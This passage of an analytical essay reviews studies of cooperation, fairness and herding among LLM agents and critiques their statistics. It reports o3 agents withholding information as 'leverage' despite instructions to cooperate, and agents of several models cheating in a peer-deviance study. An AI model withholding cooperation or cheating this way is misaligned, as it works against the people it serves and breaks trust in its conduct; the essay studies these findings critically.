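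Two studies come closer, both using Chatbot Arena ratings to measure capability, though their results are easy to misread. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ratings of eight models and how much groups of agents running on them achieved together. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives ratings for 20 models and scores for how each one divided work among others. Those scores fall as the ratings rise.

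### Ten agents that can share information for free

Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company's 100 pieces of information are spread among the agents, and a public directory shows who holds each piece. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. An agent asks other agents for the pieces it lacks and submits the task once it has all four. Each submitted task earns $10,000. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Yadav and colleagues prompt all the agents to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

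An agent here gains nothing by refusing to help, unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma. It also gains nothing by helping, so its only reason to help is the instruction. Agents that ask, answer and submit promptly can each finish two tasks every two rounds, for about 200 tasks in total. A simple program that did this averaged 204 tasks, which the researchers treat as the ceiling.

They ran each model five times. To find out why groups fell short, they had software handle one side of the exchange. In one version, software requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The first three columns show completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

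| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers | Requests answered when agents do everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 66% |
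| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate exceeds 100 per cent because its agents also sent pieces that nobody had requested.

The most surprising result is that OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it evidently knew what to ask for and how to submit a task. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15 per cent. Groups of o3 did poorly mainly because the copies failed to answer each other's requests.

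The agents' private notes suggest why. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the rules gave it nothing to bargain for. The notes fit the results, but Yadav and colleagues found these phrases with a keyword search, and a model's notes may not show what caused its choices.

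Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but asked for too little, so its groups did well only when software made the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed Flash by 48 points when agents did everything, but by only 13 when software made the requests. Most of the gap between these two models was therefore due to competence.

### Why automatic requests hurt o3-mini

Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that withhold information, because its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling when software made the requests. This is odd, because o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests when the agents made their own, and an unwilling agent should do badly in both versions.

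When software made the requests, o3-mini answered 76.5 per cent of them, which is some evidence of withholding. But the share of ready tasks it submitted also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent. Failing to submit ready tasks lowers the group's revenue even if the agent refuses no requests.

GPT-5 Mini is a clearer example of the problem. When software made the requests, the model answered 65 per cent of them instead of 45, yet its groups completed 38 tasks instead of 79. Reluctance to share cannot easily explain that drop in output.

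The agents may have had too much to read, because the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round. Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks gives roughly 820 messages per run for o3-mini, compared with 450 when its agents made the requests themselves. Agents that never have to ask for anything may also lose track of their own tasks. Both explanations concern competence, which this version of the experiment was meant to exclude but did not fully exclude, because the agents still had to submit their tasks.

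The other evidence also suggests that o3-mini failed from a lack of competence, since only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained the phrases about withholding or leverage. By contrast, o3's failure seems to come mostly from its disposition.

Two problems with the published figures add to the doubt:

- The table about the agents' notes lists 27.2 tasks per run for o3-mini, compared with 102.8 in the main results, and 156.4 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 93.5. The notes may come from other runs. But if o3-mini sometimes completes only 27 tasks under the same conditions, it does slightly worse than o3, which completed 34, and the surprising gap between the two disappears.
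- The share of ready tasks submitted can't be what its name suggests. GPT-4.1 Mini completed about 12 tasks, supposedly 11 per cent of those that were ready. That would leave about 95 ready tasks unsubmitted, although ten agents can hold only 20 tasks at a time. The measure may count a task again in each round that it waits.

A similar problem affects a follow-up with 20 agents. Yadav and colleagues write that efficiency collapsed in these larger groups, for example from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the 20-agent figures are the number of completed tasks divided by the theoretical maximum of 400, so they are not comparable with the figures for the smaller groups. When both are calculated as a share of the theoretical maximum, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell only from 80.5 to 73.2 per cent, and o3's rose slightly from 17.2 to 18.4. The falls were larger for Claude Sonnet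 4 and DeepSeek-R1, at 15 and 22 points.

### Three cheap remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the set-up. The first stated the best policy in the prompt, which was to request everything needed, send what others request, and submit as soon as possible. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages, and the agent's own past notes. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

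| Model | Clear policy | Bonus for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

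The bonus almost tripled o3's output, which supports the view that o3 could have shared more all along. It did much less for o3-mini. The researchers conclude that clear policies help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that are unwilling. GPT-5 Mini is an exception, because they class it as unwilling but the policy helped it more than the bonus did. The policy also tells agents to send what others request, so it may address unwillingness as well as a lack of competence.

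Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer tasks when information was hidden (112 ± 22, compared with 132 ± 10). The researchers suggest this is because strong cooperators rely on seeing how others are doing. But the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

For someone choosing a model, the most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any remedy, DeepSeek-R1 groups completed 68 fewer tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro groups, which looks like a large difference between the models. Adding the clear policy, a few lines of instructions, to both prompts removed that gap, with DeepSeek-R1 completing 166 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 165.

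### What eight models can show

Across the eight models, the correlation between Chatbot Arena rating and completed tasks was 0.16, on a scale from −1 (a perfect straight-line relationship in which one falls as the other rises) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relationship in which they rise together). Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few to support this. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert r with the formula

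z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With r = 0.16 and n = 8, z is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.45. The 95 per cent interval for z therefore runs from about −0.72 to 1.04, and converting back gives correlations from −0.61 to 0.78. The data fit a world in which capable models do much better, and also one in which they do much worse.

If the true correlation were 0.5, which most researchers would consider substantial, a study of eight models would find a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would require about 29 models. Even the interval above is probably too narrow, since four of the eight models come from OpenAI and may behave similarly.

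The correlation also doesn't separate competence from disposition, since both affect the number of completed tasks. A strong correlation would have been just as hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Unequal results with hardly any output

GPT-4.1 Mini, the weakest model, had by far the highest inequality in this experiment, with a Gini coefficient of 0.443. But its groups completed only about 12 tasks among ten agents, so high inequality was likely even if the agents treated each other fairly. If 12 tasks were distributed at random, some agents would finish two or three and others none, and the Gini coefficient would average 0.44.

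The same calculation for the other models shows how much inequality one would expect from chance at their level of output.

| Model | Completed tasks | Gini | Gini expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 0.078 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 0.110 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.7 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
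| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 0.217 | 0.20 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 0.206 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.8 | 0.443 | 0.44 |

No model's groups distributed completed tasks clearly less evenly than chance would. Most distributed them more evenly, probably because each agent had two tasks at a time and could not finish many more than 20. Even o3's groups, whose agents hoarded information and completed few tasks, distributed them more evenly than chance would. So the Gini coefficient here mostly reflects how many tasks the agents completed rather than how fairly they treated one another.

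### A leaderboard for dividing work

Shi and colleagues tested how a single model divides work among others. In each of 63 simulations, the model being tested assigned a series of questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers treat each assignment as a job opportunity, so a fair allocator spreads the questions evenly. An efficient one gives them to recipients that answer correctly at low cost. The overall score is

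score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

where efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. The table shows six of the 20 models and three simple rules.

| Allocator | Arena rating | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1391 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1420 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1400 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1451 | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
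| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1455 | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1442 | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose at random | | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose the most efficient recipients | | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues write that general ability is a poor predictor of skill at allocation. But across the 20 models in their table, those that people preferred, as measured by Arena rating, tended to have lower overall scores. The correlation is about −0.67, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.86 to −0.32.

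This correlation is weak evidence about fairness, because most of the effect comes from efficiency, whose correlation with rating is about −0.60. The correlation between rating and equality is only about −0.1, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.36. The researchers describe the top-rated models as sacrificing equality for efficiency, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below average on both.

Shi and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The allocators received a profile of each recipient's general ability at the start, and the top-rated models relied on these profiles more heavily, even when a recipient's results fell short of them. This is more poor judgement about evidence than unfairness, though the difference may not matter to someone judged by reputation alone.

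The overall score is also a questionable standard. Choosing at random scores higher than 15 of the 20 models. The rule that favours the most efficient recipients scores higher than all 20 despite having the worst equality in the table, so a high score doesn't show that a model is fair. The ratings also span only 72 points, which means people would prefer the top-rated model to the bottom-rated one in about 60 per cent of comparisons. A wider range of models might show a different pattern.

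One result counts against the idea that reasoning makes models less fair. When Shi and colleagues limited models to a single sentence of reasoning, the models became less equal and more efficient. DeepSeek-V3's equality fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards or threatening penalties had the opposite effect, raising equality by 0.08 on average.

### Whether reasoning models free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* is the main source for the claim that better reasoners cooperate less. In its experiment, seven agents running the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. Contributing increases the group's total but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens.

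Agents also chose between two pools each round. In one, members received another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent gave another member one token or took three away. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Average earnings per round |
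|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens. OpenAI's o1 models often free-rode. But all the reasoning models in the table come from OpenAI, and they differ from the other models in more ways than reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not, for example, compare DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, R1.

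Only the comparison among o3-mini's three reasoning settings isolates the effect of the amount of reasoning. The average contribution rises with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. If reasoning itself caused free-riding, contributions should have fallen.

More reasoning effort did not make o3-mini groups better off, however. At high effort, about two-thirds of the agents contributed at least 15 tokens and almost a third contributed five or fewer, while at low effort nearly all contributed an amount in between. The high-effort groups earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. They punished almost as often as they rewarded, and each punishment destroys more tokens than it costs, which probably explains the loss. Additional reasoning apparently produced more agents that cooperate, but also more conflict.

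A later study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), supports the more hopeful view. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models and concluded that the ability to track reputations and reciprocate seems to grow with reasoning ability. This doesn't directly contradict the results for o1, because how much a reciprocating agent contributes depends on the group it meets.

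Remembering more of the past is another capability that might help agents cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), its effect depended on the model. Three models cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma, however much history they saw. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round, but only 25 per cent when it saw 80. The models could not reason first in these runs, so something other than careful calculation must have caused the fall.

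### Competing for a limited supply

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests how AI agents share a limited resource such as electricity. In each round, four agents decide, without talking, whether to request a unit of the resource. The system can serve two of them and overloads if three or more make a request. It overloaded in 72.5 per cent of rounds with larger models (such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8 per cent with smaller ones (such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the system would have overloaded in 31 per cent of rounds.

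Coin-tossing is an unfair standard, because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own points. An agent won a point by requesting when the system did not overload, or by staying out when it did. It lost a point otherwise. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the other three also does, while an agent that stays out wins only if all three others request. Suppose each agent makes a request with probability p. Nobody can gain by behaving differently when

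(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. Agents that play this way overload the system in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were thus close to what ordinary selfish play would produce, and much of the danger came from the points system.

The larger models still did worse than that, but the reason is unclear because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may partly explain the gap. Personality clearly mattered. When three agents on larger models shared a resource that could serve only one of them, the overload rate ranged from 25 per cent for cautious agents to 89 per cent for optimistic ones.

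The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types. One type had 42 members, including 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs, and its members contributed to an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. If the system overloaded in 72.5 per cent of rounds in the large-model runs, with at least three of four agents requesting each time, those 20 agents must have contributed in at least 54 per cent of rounds on average. The type's average would then be above 20.6 per cent even if its other 23 members never contributed to an overload. Unless the 20.6 and 72.5 per cent figures come from different runs, one of them must be wrong, so this study is weak evidence that larger models cause more overloads.

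### Learning an unwritten rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some part of normative performance improves with capability. It places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, whose members all follow a hidden rule. The rules are arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door, so a model can't know them from its training data. When anyone breaks the rule, a red cross appears on them for everyone to see.

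The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. The researchers then test it in new situations, where it must complete a task, such as ordering and leaving, without breaking the rule. The models' success rates across 50 rules were:

| Newcomer | Completed the task without breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% |
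| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule (25 rules) | 88.0% |

The gap between the leading models and the small ones is far too large to be due to chance. Some of it comes from the small models' poor navigation, since they completed only 3 to 50 per cent of their tasks even when rule-breaking did not count against them. Poor navigation can't explain the differences among the leading models, which completed 86 to 96 per cent of theirs.

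GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so it had mostly failed because it hadn't worked out the rule, not because it wouldn't follow it. Even the best models were slow to learn from others. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after someone else did, and hardly at all when they saw others follow it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalized, but revised the belief only after it was penalized itself.

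Some of this skill may be imitation. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to learn a hidden norm before it could read the other agents' arguments in a debate. Agents that followed norms better also copied more of the group's unnecessary habits, even when the rules penalised them for it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested for imitation by having the whole community perform a pointless extra behaviour under the eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record. The model kept that record on six of them and never mistook the extra behaviour for the rule. Imitation therefore probably does not explain its success in *NormGym*, but other models might depend on it more.

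### Knowing a rule and keeping it

A model that can follow a rule may still break it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested this with 420 teams of agents running on seven recent models. Each team included a peer that behaved honestly, cheated or stayed silent. The table shows how many of the other agents cheated.

| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
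| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always obeyed the rule in *NormGym* once it knew the rule, cheated every time here. Anthropic's two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, were the only ones that never cheated. No ranking by general ability would predict this pattern. It fits Affonso's view that the developer matters more for cooperation than a model's size or reasoning ability, although no other developer has more than one model in the comparison.

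The peer's behaviour strongly affected DeepSeek V4 Pro but had almost no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash. It could not have influenced GPT-5.6 Sol, because none of that model's agents read the peer's message.

The strategies that models write also show that disposition can vary while competence does not. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), strategies written with a neutral attitude cooperated with each other at least 88 per cent of the time for all four models tested. With an aggressive attitude, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies still cooperated with each other 41 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost never for Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. All four models could evidently write cooperative strategies, but they differed in how aggressive they made the aggressive ones.

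### Measuring competence and preference separately

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, developed a method that avoids much of this confusion. Their "litmus tests" give a model a choice between goals that conflict. One asks it to assign tasks to workers, where the most productive assignment is not the most equal one. Each test produces three scores:

- The litmus score shows where the model comes down between the two goals, for example efficiency and equality.
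- The reliability score shows how consistently it does so.
- The competency score shows how well it performs the same kind of task when it has only one clear goal.

A Gini coefficient alone does not show whether a model divides work unequally because it prefers efficiency or because it cannot divide work equally. If the model achieves near-perfect equality when told to pursue equality alone, its usual unequal division shows a preference for efficiency, whereas if it fails, that division reveals little about its preferences.

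Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, newer ones generally had higher competency and reliability scores. Their choices are becoming more deliberate and consistent, but not necessarily fairer, since a model with perfect scores on both measures could consistently prefer efficiency to equality. A model's ability does not determine how much efficiency a manager should give up for equality, and Fish and colleagues do not treat either end of the scale as correct.

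The tendencies that the litmus scores measure seem to carry over to other settings. Models that favoured equality in assigning tasks also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two separate evaluations. A company that chooses a model because it favours equality may therefore also get some political leanings.

In bargaining, too, more skilled agents do not always reach fairer deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents running on Claude reached efficient deals, meaning those with close to the highest possible total gain, in 21.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. But Claude's efficient deals were often lopsided, and the two models were about equally likely to reach a deal that was both efficient and fair (8.5 and 8.1 per cent).

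### Which parts plausibly improve

More capable models are most likely to improve on the parts of normative performance that a model can get wrong by mistake, such as working out an unwritten rule, applying a stated one, calculating a sustainable catch and remembering to ask colleagues for what it needs. *NormGym* supports this for unwritten rules. GovSim supports it for shared resources, since models that could calculate a sustainable harvest lasted longer. In these cases a weak model harms others unintentionally, and a more capable one should harm them less.

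There is no good evidence that willingness to share, honesty or concern for equality also rises with capability. The correlation across eight models is too imprecise to show whether they do, and the 20-model leaderboard shows hardly any relation between rating and equality. The contrasts between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that two highly capable models can differ about as much as any two models.

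The claim that reasoning makes models selfish is no better established. It fits o1-mini and o1-preview fairly well, but the comparison within o3-mini suggests the opposite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, was the most cooperative model Yadav and colleagues tested. More capability probably makes a model better at pursuing whatever its training and prompt lead it to pursue.

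Researchers could test whether capability and good conduct are related much better than they have so far. A better study would need to cover about 30 models from many developers, use several prompts for each model, and score competence and disposition separately. It would also have to compare models within each developer's range, because a developer whose models are both capable and cooperative could otherwise create a correlation by itself. Until someone does this, a buyer who wants a fair agent has to test for fairness directly, ideally on a task so easy that any model is capable of acting fairly.

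## The risks of running every agent on one model family

A buyer who tests several models and finds one that behaves well will probably want to run every agent on it. Other buyers who see the same results may do the same, and any flaw the tests missed then affects all their agents. Farmers run a similar risk when they plant a single variety of wheat in every field, which is where the word "monoculture" comes from.

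### Why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can cause harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would make better hires overall if both kept their own evaluators.

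To see why, suppose a simplified case in which one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own reviewers recognise the outstanding applicant 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the algorithm does so 85 per cent of the time. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring that applicant.

| | Firm B uses its own reviewers | Firm B uses the algorithm |
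|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its own reviewers | A 45.5%, B 45.5% (total 91%) | A 40.25%, B 55.25% (total 95.5%) |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A 55.25%, B 40.25% (total 95.5%) | A 42.5%, B 42.5% (total 85%) |

When both firms use their own reviewers, the outstanding applicant goes unhired only if both sets of reviewers fail, which happens 9 per cent of the time. When both use the algorithm, the second firm works from the same ranking as the first and repeats its mistake, so the applicant goes unhired 15 per cent of the time. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by switching to the algorithm, but both end up worse off when both switch. Their combined outcome is best when they use different methods.

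The result depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it were right more than 91 per cent of the time, two firms that shared it would do better than two firms with independent reviewers.

### Five lenders and one applicant

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied how monoculture affects the people being judged. They call it "outcome homogenisation" when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently.

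Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and every applicant applies to all five. The number of creditworthy applicants who get no loan depends on how much the lenders' errors overlap.

| Lenders' errors | Wrongly rejected by all five | Compared with independent errors | Wrongly rejected by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.032% | 1 | 33% |
| Identical for three lenders, independent for the other two | 0.8% | 25 times | 51% |
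| Separate models that struggle with the same unusual files | 1.6% | 49 times | 47% |
| Identical for all five | 20% | 625 times | 80% |

The first figure is five 0.2s multiplied together. The second row has only three separate decisions, so its figure is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2. The third row assumes that no two lenders share a model, but that a fifth of applicants have unusual files. Each lender wrongly rejects 60 per cent of unusual files and 10 per cent of ordinary ones, so its overall error rate is still 20 per cent.

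In every row, the average applicant receives one wrongful rejection. Sharing a model concentrates these errors on the same people and spares most others, without adding any errors in this example. Whether that is worse depends on how the harm from repeated rejections adds up. Someone rejected by one lender can usually borrow from another, so a single rejection does little harm, while five may mean not buying a home. If each rejection did the same damage, for example by costing a fixed fee, the total harm would be the same in every row.

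No lender could tell from its own records which row it was in, because each would see an error rate of 20 per cent.

Identical errors are an extreme case, because lenders that share a model would still write different prompts and give their agents different information about applicants. In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects depending on how developers adapted it. Those models are old, so the results are only a rough guide to agents that differ mainly in their prompts.

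### How much a change of developer helps

A lender that chooses a model from a different developer than its competitors may still repeat their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

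Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, so using models from different developers helps. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. This is a problem for careful buyers, who tend to choose among the most accurate models. Some of the agreement might be harmless, because two good models will also agree when the answer key is wrong. Still, a simulated hiring market in the same study behaved as the theory of monoculture predicts.

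Correlated errors also limit what an organisation gains from adding agents to a team. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a formula for how many independent agents a team of N agents is worth:

effective size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here c describes how much the agents overlap, and β how quickly the overlap weakens as the team grows. If β is 0, the formula is the standard one for correlated measurements, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. In the third row of the lender table, the correlation between any two lenders' errors is 0.25. With c at that value and β at 0, five agents are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and a hundred to 3.9, and the limit is four. If β is 1 or more, the effective size keeps growing in proportion to the team. A buyer therefore needs to know how the overlap changes with team size before paying for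 more agents.

### Herding in populations of one model

Agents that share a model's mistakes can make those mistakes worse by copying one another. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, songs that led early tended to pull further ahead, and the most popular songs differed between worlds.

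In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for 168,480 agents. They used 13 models, and each population ran on only one. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

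For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing other agents' recommendations. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, each title appeared with the number of recommendations it had received so far. In another eight worlds, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

Even when the agents could not see any counts, they concentrated on fewer songs than people did. The Gini coefficient, which here measures inequality between songs rather than agents, averaged 0.446 across the 13 models, compared with 0.187 for people. One likely reason is that agents with different personas still share one model's taste. But people heard different songs and chose how many to sample, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a qualitative benchmark.

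Showing the counts raised the models' average Gini coefficient to 0.706, and sorting the songs by popularity raised it to 0.794. For people, the figures were about 0.34 and 0.50. The table shows what determined a song's success when the list was sorted by popularity. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Correlation between popularity and independent taste | Correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and later ones |
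|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma population, the first 30 of 720 agents almost completely determined which songs succeeded, and their choices were only weakly related to what Gemma agents recommended on their own. But a high figure in the last column doesn't always mean copying, because agents with the same taste would also choose similarly on their own.

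Hashemi and colleagues conclude that populations of language models are generally far more prone to herding than people. On their main measure of how far recommendations moved from independent taste, the models' average was four to nine times the human figure. But by the correlation above, six of the 13 models, including the first four in the table, stayed closer to their independent taste than people did. People's later choices moved back towards the songs they liked independently in 15 of 16 worlds, while the models showed no consistent movement in either direction.

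More capable models herded less. With the sorted list, the correlation between a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its departure from independent taste was −0.85. However, the models that reason before answering, which mostly had higher scores, had more concentrated tastes even without any counts, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.528, compared with 0.395 for the other models.

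If the songs were suppliers and the agents were purchasing assistants, hiding the counts would prevent an early lead from snowballing. It would not help a supplier that the shared model tends not to choose. A mix of models might help such a supplier, but the experiment included no mixed populations.

### How group size changes a shared bias

The agents in the music experiment saw a running total for the whole population, but a group can also settle on one option when each agent sees only what its own partners chose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until everyone uses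 the same word or time runs out.

A slight preference among individual agents can make a large group's choice nearly certain. Suppose each agent independently chooses between two words, picking the first 55 per cent of the time, and the group adopts whichever word gets more votes. The first word wins about 57 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 84 per cent with 101 and 99.9 per cent with 1,001. This voting model can explain why a bias grows, but not why one appears where there was none or changes direction.

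Flint and colleagues found all three effects in populations running on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ. A single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents usually settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

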